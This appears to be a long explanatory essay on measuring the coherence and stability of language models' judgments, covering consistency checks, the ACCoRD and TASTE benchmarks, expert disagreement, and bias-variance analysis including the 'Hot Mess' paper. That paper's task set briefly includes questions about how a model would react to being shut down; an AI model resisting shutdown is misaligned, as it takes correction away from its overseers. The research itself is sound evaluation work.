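The use of coherence to test systems that people can't grade goes back to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who considered models that outperform every human in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They start with inputs whose relation to each other people can verify, work out how the correct answers must therefore be related, and look for cases where the model's answers aren't related that way. Each case proves that the model made at least one mistake, but doesn't show which answer is wrong.

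Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Even a beginner knows that rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who is winning. The researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The rating moved by more than 0.05 in about 20 per cent of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or roughly 180 of them. In another check, they compared Leela's ratings before and after its own recommended move. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions, which makes it stronger, cut the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but didn't eliminate them.

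They then tested two language models on forecasts, which nobody can mark until the events happen.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) and P(not X) add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for successive years move only in the possible direction, such as a sprint record that never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
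| Bayes' rule | P(X given Y) × P(Y) equals P(Y given X) × P(X) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are long out of date. The rows also measure violations differently, although a strong violation is a score above 0.2 in every row. For negation, the two probabilities must add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. Fluri and colleagues take the last row to suggest that harder constraints still reveal errors as models improve, but GPT-4 may have done badly on Bayes' rule partly because the test was stricter.

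Noise explains only a small part of the results. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same question four times word for word, 6 per cent of the tests produced a strong violation, compared with about 30 per cent when they worded it four different ways.

The researchers also tried to make the models more coherent by telling them to work out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on paraphrases and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent on Bayes' rule. Each rise is only five more failures, so both could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the improvement spread to the other checks, which matters because a company can train a model only on the checks it has thought of.

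In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether suspects should get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Fluri and colleagues suspect that this rate was low because each case contained only a few facts, which makes it easy for a model to follow a simple rule. A model that always recommended the cheaper proposal would also be very coherent, because it would be following a simple rule.

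These checks also assume that a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. If the funder pays for A because of a forecast that attackers will succeed, she puts more attackers to work and makes the forecast more likely to come true. Several forecasts could then each be right if people acted on them, and comparing answers from separate conversations doesn't account for this.

### Coherence on conceptual questions

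According to *LogiConBench*, a benchmark that generates harder logical problems, the best models already score above 95 per cent on older tests of logical consistency. But to answer the funder's questions, a model has to rely mostly on argument, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call conceptual reasoning in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. At Redwood Research and Anthropic, they built a benchmark called ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) to measure whether models' answers to such questions cohere.

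ACCoRD asks models for probabilities or for rankings of options and checks whether the answers are compatible. One of its constraints is the conjunction rule from the start of this section, with separate instances of a model answering the two questions. Models wrote close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 themselves, and only those count towards the index. Checking matters because a faulty constraint would penalise a coherent model. If Y doesn't quite follow from X, for example, a model can reasonably give Y the lower probability.

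ACCoRD makes up 20 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20 per cent is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, and the remaining 60 per cent is LMCA, which compares models' ratings of arguments with those of experts. A score of 100 on ACCoRD means perfect consistency. The LMCA score is a correlation with the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks. Even an ideal model would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts don't fully agree. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

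On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Four fifths of the score comes from the other two benchmarks, so it is not a measure of coherence. On ACCoRD alone, which tests whether a model's answers on conceptual questions are compatible, the best model was still well short of perfect consistency, and Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain when models will reach it. Models have come closer to mastering the specialised subject that DTBench tests, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly.

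Cooper and colleagues conclude that if a model's answers to a set of questions conflict, people shouldn't by default trust its reasoning on that set. They also conclude that if a model is very inconsistent on conceptual questions in general, its conceptual reasoning is probably poor.

The first conclusion rests on logic, since conflicting answers can't all be right. But how much less the funder should trust the model depends on the size of the conflict. If the model had answered 0.55 and 0.56, she could ignore the difference. A gap of 0.30 would mean at least one answer was off by 0.15 or more.

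Oesterheld tested a claim related to the second conclusion, which is empirical. He collected 398 reworded versions of arguments from LMCA and compared how consistently models rated the original and reworded versions with how well their ratings matched the experts'. Across 32 models, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.38, so one accounts for about 14 per cent of the variance in the other. Adding one outlier cut the correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 nano was among the most consistent models, although Vardi and Sedoc found that it reversed its recommendation on 78 of 100 questions. The two results are compatible because Vardi and Sedoc counted any single reversal, while Oesterheld averaged over 20 to 40 replies.

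Oesterheld ultimately wants to use consistency in training. People who disagree about whether insects are conscious can still agree that "ants are conscious" is no more probable than "at least one kind of insect is conscious", so a developer could reward a model for respecting that constraint without settling the question. This would be most useful if making a model more consistent also made it a better judge. As a crude test, Oesterheld gave GPT-5 Nano 116 randomly assembled prompts and found that its consistency and accuracy were only weakly correlated across them (0.24). The same test on Claude Haiku 3 gave a correlation of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

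Models can also contradict themselves when they express one preference in two formats. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, each answer was reasonable on its own, but together they didn't fit a single ranking of the options. A funder who asks a model to choose between A and B and also to score each out of ten could likewise find that it chooses A but scores B higher. The post recommends testing choices and scores together, and warns against relying on the highest reasoning settings to remove the conflict.

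### When a high probability counts as belief

Another difficulty is that yes-or-no answers can conflict even when the probabilities behind them are coherent. According to the Lockean thesis, to believe a claim is to give it a probability above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a model gives each of two unrelated claims a probability of 0.8. The model counts as believing each claim, but not that both are true, because the probability of that is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the funder asked whether each claim is true and then whether both are, she would get "yes", "yes" and "no", and might mistake a coherent model for an incoherent one.

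Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief avoids this clash. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) summarises the theory as requiring that confidence in a belief stay above the threshold when the believer supposes any other claim she doesn't disbelieve. Leitgeb calls this requirement the Humean thesis.

Under the theory, the model believes neither claim, which resolves the example. The model doesn't believe that both claims are true, so it doesn't disbelieve that at least one is false, which has a probability of 0.36. If at least one is false, the first claim's probability is 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, well below 0.7. This avoids the clash, but it means that a claim with a probability of 0.8 may not count as a belief. A model rarely has grounds for near certainty on research questions, so few of its verdicts would count as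 beliefs.

### Graded belief stability

Leitgeb's standard is all or nothing, so one awkward supposition disqualifies a belief just as surely as a thousand. Dies and colleagues replace it with a fraction, graded belief stability:

γ(c) = (number of claims x for which Pr(c | x) > t) / (number of claims x)

Here c is the belief, t is the threshold, and x ranges over every other claim in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve. Pr(c | x) is the probability of c supposing that x is true. A belief that survives every supposition has a γ of 1.

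Dies and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The probabilities below are invented, and t is 0.45. Norminsk and Jamoates are made-up places, so the model should have no opinion about them.

| Supposition | "Oslo is in Norway" | "Paris is in France" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.84 | – |
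| Oslo is in Norway | – | 0.85 |
| Surat is in India | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| γ | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |

The researchers didn't ask the models for these probabilities. They took them from probes, which read a model's internal activity, in four steps.

1. They trained a probe to label statements as true, false or neither, using statements about made-up things as examples of "neither". The probe's most probable label determined whether a new statement counted as a belief, a disbelief or a case of suspended judgment. A false statement could count as a belief, because only the probe's reading mattered.
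2. They set t at the lowest "true" probability among the statements that counted as beliefs. With three labels, this can be as low as a third.
3. They trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given x, c", and used its "true" probability as an estimate of Pr(c | x).
4. They counted how often the estimate exceeded t.

A weakness of the third step is that the second probe's training labels depend only on whether x and c are each true, not on whether one bears on the other. When x is false, the correct label is "neither", whatever c is. "Given Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" and "Given Oslo is in Sweden, Paris is in France" would get the same label, although only the first pair conflicts. The probe may still pick up the conflict from the model's internal activity, but it isn't trained to. So γ may partly measure how many of the suppositions the probe treats as false.

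Dies and colleagues applied the method to 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The statements were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average γ of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

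γ doesn't appear to merely measure how strongly a model holds each belief, since a belief's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in γ. Models partly shared the remaining variation. In 99 per cent of comparisons between two models, beliefs that were unusually fragile in one tended to be fragile in the other, though the typical correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could come from the statements or the probes rather than from the way the models connect their beliefs.

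At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of claims had exactly coherent probabilities, meaning that they satisfied every constraint. Small adjustments, typically of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability, would have made the others coherent. But even a small adjustment can move a probability across the threshold, so the γ scores might change more than one would expect from these figures.

To test whether γ predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had nearly equal probability but different γ. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved each time. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was small, between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points per challenge. The measure counted movement in either direction,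 so a model that became more confident in its answer could score the same as one that became less confident.

The individual results are also imprecise. Of the 36 confidence intervals, 11 were entirely above zero, 24 included zero and one was entirely below it. If γ had no link to behaviour, only about one of the 36 should have been entirely above zero by chance. γ is probably linked to behaviour in some models, but it is too weak a guide for the funder to predict which verdicts will survive a challenge.

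Applying the method to her question would be harder still. The models date from February 2024 to March 2025, and she would be using a much more capable one. She would also have no labelled statements about the merits of proposals to train the probes on. A second way of estimating Pr(c | x) ranked beliefs similarly but pushed most γ scores close to 1, so a γ of 0.8 has no fixed meaning outside the study that produced it.

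The funder can borrow the idea without the probes by asking the model to suppose things. Say that the model gives A a probability of 0.60 of being the better proposal. In new conversations, she asks it to suppose first that attackers will keep their best methods secret, and then that they won't. It answers 0.40 and 0.50. These answers conflict with the first one, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the two:

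P(c) = P(c | x) × P(x) + P(c | not x) × P(not x)

The overall figure has to lie between 0.40 and 0.50, whatever the chance of secrecy. If she took enough samples to rule out noise, she would know that the model's opinion of A is inconsistent with its account of what A's success depends on.

A drop in probability can be correct in this test. If A works only when attackers publish their methods, the model should rate it lower when told to suppose they won't. A verdict on a research question can therefore have a low γ because the model correctly accounts for how much the verdict depends on.

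### False but coherent answers

A false set of beliefs can satisfy every constraint. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that internal signals reliably reveal prompt injection. It gives Proposal B's detector a 0.90 chance of catching most new attacks, a 0.10 chance of failing to, and a 0.80 chance of both catching them and being cheap to run. The numbers fit together because they all follow from the same mistake. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model can pass their checks and still make errors.

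Training a model to be coherent could even make this worse. When two answers conflict, the model can make them agree by correcting the wrong one or by changing the right one to match it, and a reward based only on consistency would be the same in either case.

The more coherent of two models is not always the more accurate. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.90 that attackers will break most current defences within a year, and 0.92 that they will do so and developers will retrain their models in response. These probabilities are incoherent, because two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Another model gives 0.10 and 0.05, which are coherent. If both events happen, the funder will have been much better served by the first model, because its probabilities were closer to the outcome.

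## How stable models are when judging AI safety research

The funder's question about A and B is modeled on those in TASTE, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues gave each pair of proposals to 19 models several times, so the benchmark also shows how much verdicts on such questions vary when nothing relevant has changed.

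### Where the right answers come from

TASTE checks verdicts against researchers' opinions because it has no experimental results. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which new researchers spend four months on a safety project. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have prompted each proposal, and they added some questions of their own. For each of the 45 questions they kept, the same model then wrote, filtered and polished three new proposals, for a total of 135.

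Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, with about six minutes for each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

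A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the right answer. A single proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. The two proposals address the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark reflects that person's taste more than anyone else's.

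To estimate how often another expert would agree with the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each label with the scores of researchers who had read the proposals but hadn't discussed them with the person who gave the label. Often none of these outsiders had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew each proposal's score separately, sometimes from different people. Excluding ties, the scores agreed with the label 77 per cent of the time. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where one outsider had scored both proposals. Without the four most common proposals, agreement was about 70 per cent.

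A model could in principle beat 77 per cent, because the labels and the outsiders both make mistakes. If each matches the prevailing preference among researchers with the same probability q, independently of the other, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.77 when q is about 0.87. Under that assumption, a model that always picked the prevailing preference would score about 87 per cent.

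### How well the models did

Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 60 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst, 41 per cent. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times in twenty. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance that at least one did as well as Fable 5. The models' scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 that guessing alone would produce. So for most of these models, the ranking is almost no evidence of which has better judgment.

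The case for Fable 5 is somewhat stronger than its overall score suggests. Its score rose from 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort to 60 per cent at its highest. On the 74 pairs from different questions, it scored 69 per cent when shown the questions, which would rarely happen by guessing. Noisy labels don't seem to have limited the models' scores much. Even on the 63 pairs where most of the outsiders' comparisons supported the label, Fable 5 scored 64 per cent and Kimi K3, the runner-up, scored 57 per cent.

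These headline scores measure how well each model predicted a particular researcher's scores for the proposals, after being told to ignore its own taste. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Opus 5 rose from 51 to 62 per cent, tying the much smaller Haiku 4.5 for first place. Fable 5 stayed at 60, and Sonnet 5 fell from 52 to 46. With so few pairs, changes of this size could be chance, but a funder choosing which model to consult would have got a different answer from each version of the test.

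Models do much better at research decisions when they can use experimental results to correct themselves. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and had them design one experiment after another, while a separate coding agent ran each one and reported the result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models get no such results when they judge proposals for TASTE or choose between A and B.

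More capable models don't always do better on these pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on the main version of TASTE.

### Swapping the order and asking again

Baig and colleagues measured stability by swapping the order of the two proposals and, separately, by repeating the question unchanged. For each test, they recorded how far the model's probability for a proposal moved and averaged this over the pairs. The table shows results for nine of the 19 models.

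| Model | Mean change after swapping the order (points) | Mean change on resampling (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 8 | 59% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 5 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20 | 14 | 56% |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 3 | 55% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25 | 16 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 8 | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 19 | 41% |

The first column includes the ordinary variation shown in the second. Changing the order of the proposals seems to add nothing to that variation for Fable 5 and Kimi K3, but it roughly triples the change for Opus 4.6. A funder who tested Opus 4.6 only by repeating the same question would think it one of the most stable models available and would miss its sensitivity to which proposal comes first.

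The mean change in probability doesn't give the number of flips, and it favours models that give noncommittal probabilities. A model that gave every proposal exactly 50 per cent would have a mean change of zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose between proposals.

Across the 19 models, those whose judgments shifted more when the order of the proposals changed tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46. The order can't have directly lowered their accuracy much, because Baig and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders before scoring its verdict. If the link is real, a more likely explanation is that order most affects models that detect little difference between the proposals themselves.

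But 19 models are too few to establish much. Treating them as independent gives a 95 per cent interval for the correlation of about −0.76 to −0.01, but they aren't independent, since nine come from Anthropic and all 19 judged the same 92 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also strongly affects the correlation, because it was the least accurate model and the second most sensitive to order. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.28.

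The link between accuracy and change on resampling is even weaker. The correlation in the published averages is about −0.33, and it shrinks to −0.04 without Gemini 3.1 Pro. TASTE therefore offers slight evidence that order-sensitive models are worse judges, and almost none that models whose answers vary more between samples are. A strong relationship between stability and judgment could still exist, but it would be hard to detect because most of the accuracy scores could be due to chance.

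The funder shouldn't trust a model more because its answers stay steady across samples. When Opus 4.6 was resampled, its probabilities moved by only about 3 points, the joint smallest change of any model, but it matched the researchers on just 45 per cent of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash moved by 14 points and matched them on 56 per cent. The difference in accuracy amounts to about ten pairs and could be chance, but there is no sign that steadiness made Opus 4.6 a better judge.

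Opus 4.6 may have scored low because it wrote the proposals and its ratings helped decide which ones survived. The remaining proposals may therefore differ mainly in ways it can't detect. When asked for its own judgment, it scored 50 per cent.

### Showing or hiding the question

Baig and colleagues also gave the models each pair with and without the questions that had prompted the proposals. The models received the same scoring guide as the researchers, which included a statement that every proposal answered its question well enough and an instruction for researchers to focus on the content. Seeing the question therefore shouldn't have affected the models' verdicts much.

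On the 18 pairs that share a question, it affected them considerably.

| Model | Accuracy with the question shown | Accuracy with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 50% |

These five models gained 17 points on average when the question was hidden. Of all 19 models, 16 did better with the question hidden, two did worse, and Opus 4.6 stayed the same. On pairs from different questions, hiding the questions made no difference on average for the five models in the table.

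A gain of 17 points means that, for a typical one of these models, the question changed the verdict on at least three of the 18 pairs. The true number may be higher, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out in the average. Eighteen pairs is a tiny sample, and the models' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks because they all judged the same pairs. Still, the pattern is hard to attribute to ordinary variation between samples, since it appears in models from several companies and is nearly always in the same direction.

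Most of the models disagreed with the researchers on well over half the pairs when they could see the question, and hiding it only improved their accuracy to about the level of guessing. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82 per cent of these pairs, so the comparisons weren't especially difficult for people.

The written reasons suggest that the models went wrong by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort the reasons by whether the verdict rested mainly on this. For pairs with a shared question, 42 per cent of the reasons did, compared with 5 per cent for the other pairs. People may even mark a proposal down for answering its question well. During the discussions, one researcher disliked a proposal for "just executing the prompt".

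Someone else might want the question to count. A funder who is worried about prompt injection, for example, wouldn't be helped by a brilliant proposal on another subject. If fit matters to her, the model is responding to relevant information when it changes its verdict after she states her problem. But if she has already decided that both proposals address the problem, she would do better to leave the question out than to tell the model to ignore it, since the models in TASTE were told to ignore it and mostly didn't.

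### How often experts agree with each other

Before discussion, and with no filtering by confidence, TASTE's researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed coins. Two people who each independently picked the better proposal 62 per cent of the time would agree about 53 per cent of the time. So would two samples from the funder's model, which picks A in 62 of 100 samples.

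Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement with researchers outside it, which was 53 per cent before and 49 per cent after. When researchers felt strongly confident in their judgments, agreement rose from 59 per cent before discussion to 68 per cent after. Also requiring a gap of at least two points raised agreement to 83 per cent on pairs with a shared question, but only 18 comparisons met both conditions.

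Talking seems to have done more than average out two people's errors. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores, agreement was 57 per cent, no better than for one strongly confident person working alone. However, the samples are small, and the researchers who were still strongly confident after a discussion weren't confident about all the same proposals as before.

Comparing the 77 per cent for people with the 60 per cent for Fable 5 is misleading. The human figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, and from pairs chosen because one of them saw a large difference, whereas the models worked alone. Comparing the models' scores with the 53 per cent would be equally misleading, because that figure includes many close calls that the benchmark leaves out.

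Two researchers can each give the same verdict every time and still disagree with each other, because they have different expectations or priorities. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

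Another 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and 6 per cent because both researchers found the text confusing. In these cases the same researcher might well give a different score on a second reading. TASTE can't show how often that happens, because the researchers rescored the proposals only after hearing a colleague's opinion, so a changed score could be a correction, a concession or a warranted update.

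NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning, ran larger experiments on peer review in 2014 and 2021, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 26 per cent of these papers in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again.

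The committees' 77 per cent agreement in 2021 equals TASTE's human figure, but it is a weaker result. A conference rejects most papers, so two committees would often agree even if they chose at random. If each accepted a random quarter of the submissions, they would agree on 62.5 per cent of them, whereas random choices between two proposals would agree half the time. However, the committees had to judge every paper they received, including the borderline ones.

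Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attribute half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They also found no correlation between the accepted papers' scores and their later citations. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but the result is a reason not to treat reviewers' agreement as proof that they are right.

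### How often experts agree with themselves

The two NeurIPS committees had different members, so their disagreements combine lasting differences in taste with each reviewer's own inconsistency. Measuring inconsistency alone is easier with a model, which can be resampled, than with a person, who has to review the same work twice, far enough apart that they don't just remember their first answer.

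Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) ran such a test on software professionals in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*. Over three months, seven people estimated how much work 60 programming tasks would take, and six of the tasks came up twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71 per cent on average, but the correlation between them was 0.7, so the estimators were fairly consistent about which tasks were larger.

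Judging whether two researchers could finish a project in four months partly means estimating effort. Judging whether the project matters is less like that, and seven programmers are a small group, so the result gives only a rough human standard. It still suggests that an expert reviewer who scored the funder's proposals in March and again in June could easily give her different numbers, so she shouldn't reject a model merely because its stated probability moves by a few points.

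### AI reviewers that score the same paper again

In *Can ChatGPT Evaluate Research Quality?* (2024), Mike Thelwall, who studies research evaluation, had ChatGPT-4 score 51 of his own articles 15 times each, using the guidelines of Britain's national research assessment. The scores from a single round had an average correlation of 0.28 with his own scores. When he averaged each article's scores across all 15 rounds, the correlation rose to 0.51.

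The size of that rise indicates how noisy the single scores were. If ρ is the correlation between two rounds, and the rounds differ only by independent noise, averaging k of them multiplies the correlation with an outside standard by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Averaging 15 rounds of ChatGPT's scores raised their correlation with Thelwall's opinion of his own work from 0.28 to 0.51, which implies a correlation between rounds (ρ) of about 0.26. On that estimate, one round predicted the next slightly less well than it predicted Thelwall's opinion. The model is old and the standard is one man's opinion, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current models.

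Thelwall's *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) raises a different doubt, about what models base their scores on. A newer model's scores, averaged over 30 rounds, had a correlation of 0.67 with the human scores, and the model did best when it saw only the title and abstract of each article. It couldn't read the methods in that case, so it can't have based its scores on whether the experiments were sound. It may have relied on signs that usually accompany good work, such as an ambitious topic or a clearly stated finding. TASTE's proposals contain fewer of these signs because one model wrote them all to the same format and length.

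*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for automating the whole research process, including an AI reviewer that can combine several reviews of the same paper. Combining reviews made the reviewer's scores less variable but did little to bring its verdicts closer to a conference's decisions.

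## Consistent error, random error and what averaging can repair

Averaging a model's answers removes only the part of the error that changes from one answer to the next (its variance), not the part that recurs every time (its bias). Averaging helped a great deal with ChatGPT's scores for Thelwall's articles, but very little with The AI Scientist's reviewer.

### Splitting an error in two

Suppose that Proposal A really is better. Score a verdict for A as 1 and a verdict for B as 0, so that the right answer y is 1. Let V be the model's verdict on one occasion and μ its average over many samples. The error of a single verdict is y − V, which equals (y − μ) + (μ − V). Squaring this and averaging over samples gives

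E[(y − V)²] = (y − μ)² + E[(V − μ)²]

where E means the average. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(y − μ)(μ − V), but it averages to zero because V's deviations from its own average cancel out.

If the model gives the right verdict with probability p, then μ is p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the probability of a wrong verdict.

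| Chance of a right verdict | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The worse model is more stable. Two of its verdicts match 82 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the better model.

Averaging k independent verdicts divides the variance by k but doesn't change the bias. With 25 samples, the better model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.17, while the worse model's error falls only from 0.90 to 0.81.

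The funder can measure the variance but not the squared bias. Her split of 62 to 38 gives a variance of 0.24 whichever proposal is better. The squared bias is 0.14 if A is better and 0.38 if B is, and she can't determine which value is correct by drawing more samples.

### The hot mess measurements

Researchers can measure both terms on questions with known answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did so to find out whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by blundering inconsistently. They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

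error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals include all the questions in a test. The score is 0 if every mistake recurs each time and 1 if the mistakes are purely random. It does not measure whether verdicts on related questions are compatible.

A low error-incoherence score isn't necessarily good. For a one-word verdict on a single yes-or-no question, the formula gives p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p, the probability that the model is right. A model that is right one time in ten therefore scores 0.1, lower than the 0.6 of a model that is right six times in ten.

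The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions about how a model would react to, for example, being shut down. They generally drew at least 30 samples per question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the samples used ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt.

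Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on every task. Harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short replies to the same question. On GPQA, the longer half of the replies had considerably higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The extra randomness therefore seems to have replaced consistent mistakes instead of adding to them.

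The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on MMLU. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were as random or slightly more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The paper also reports a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, organisations and AI systems to be less coherent, but this is evidence only about people's impressions.

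In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a model with almost no error could still have very high error-incoherence, and that a broken model with one fixed output would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, accepts the point about the broken model and calls the relationship between incoherence and model size complex, but maintains that the link with task length is "extremely robust". In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with size as inconsistent.

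*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a rival explanation for the link with length. On many questions, a short argument can support few answers and a long argument can support more. Longer replies would then spread over more answers whichever model wrote them. Which explanation is right matters for predicting how future AI will fail, but it matters less to the funder, who should expect long arguments about two close proposals to reach different conclusions either way.

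Some of this randomness may be fixable with less compute than averaging takes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that much of it comes from models losing track of information they received early in a long task. The post proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the decision and checking whether the mistakes disappear.

### What a vote does

In majority voting, a user draws several samples and takes the most common verdict. Unlike averaging, this gives a plain A or B. Suppose a model is right on 60 per cent of two-option questions. It might have a 0.6 chance of being right on every question, or a 0.9 chance on half of them and a 0.3 chance on the rest.

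| Samples in the vote | Accuracy if every question has 0.6 | Accuracy if half have 0.9 and half 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 58% |
| 25 | 85% | 51% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% |

A majority vote of 25 samples is almost always right on the questions where each sample has a 0.9 chance of being right, but only about 2 per cent of the time on those where the chance is 0.3, which averages to 51 per cent. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer to a question stable, whether that answer is right or wrong.

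Two separate votes of 25 match 98 per cent of the time in the mixed case and 74 per cent of the time in the uniform case. A tester who judged by repeatability would therefore prefer the model in the mixed case, even though voting had reduced its accuracy.

Voting does harm because it rounds. Averaging keeps a leaning of 0.3 at 0.3, but voting pushes it almost to 0, which roughly doubles the squared bias from 0.49 to 0.97. If the funder can use a probability, she should average the stated probabilities instead of voting. If she needs a verdict, she should keep the tally with it, because with her 62–38 split a majority vote of 25 samples would pick A about 89 per cent of the time, making a near tie look settled.

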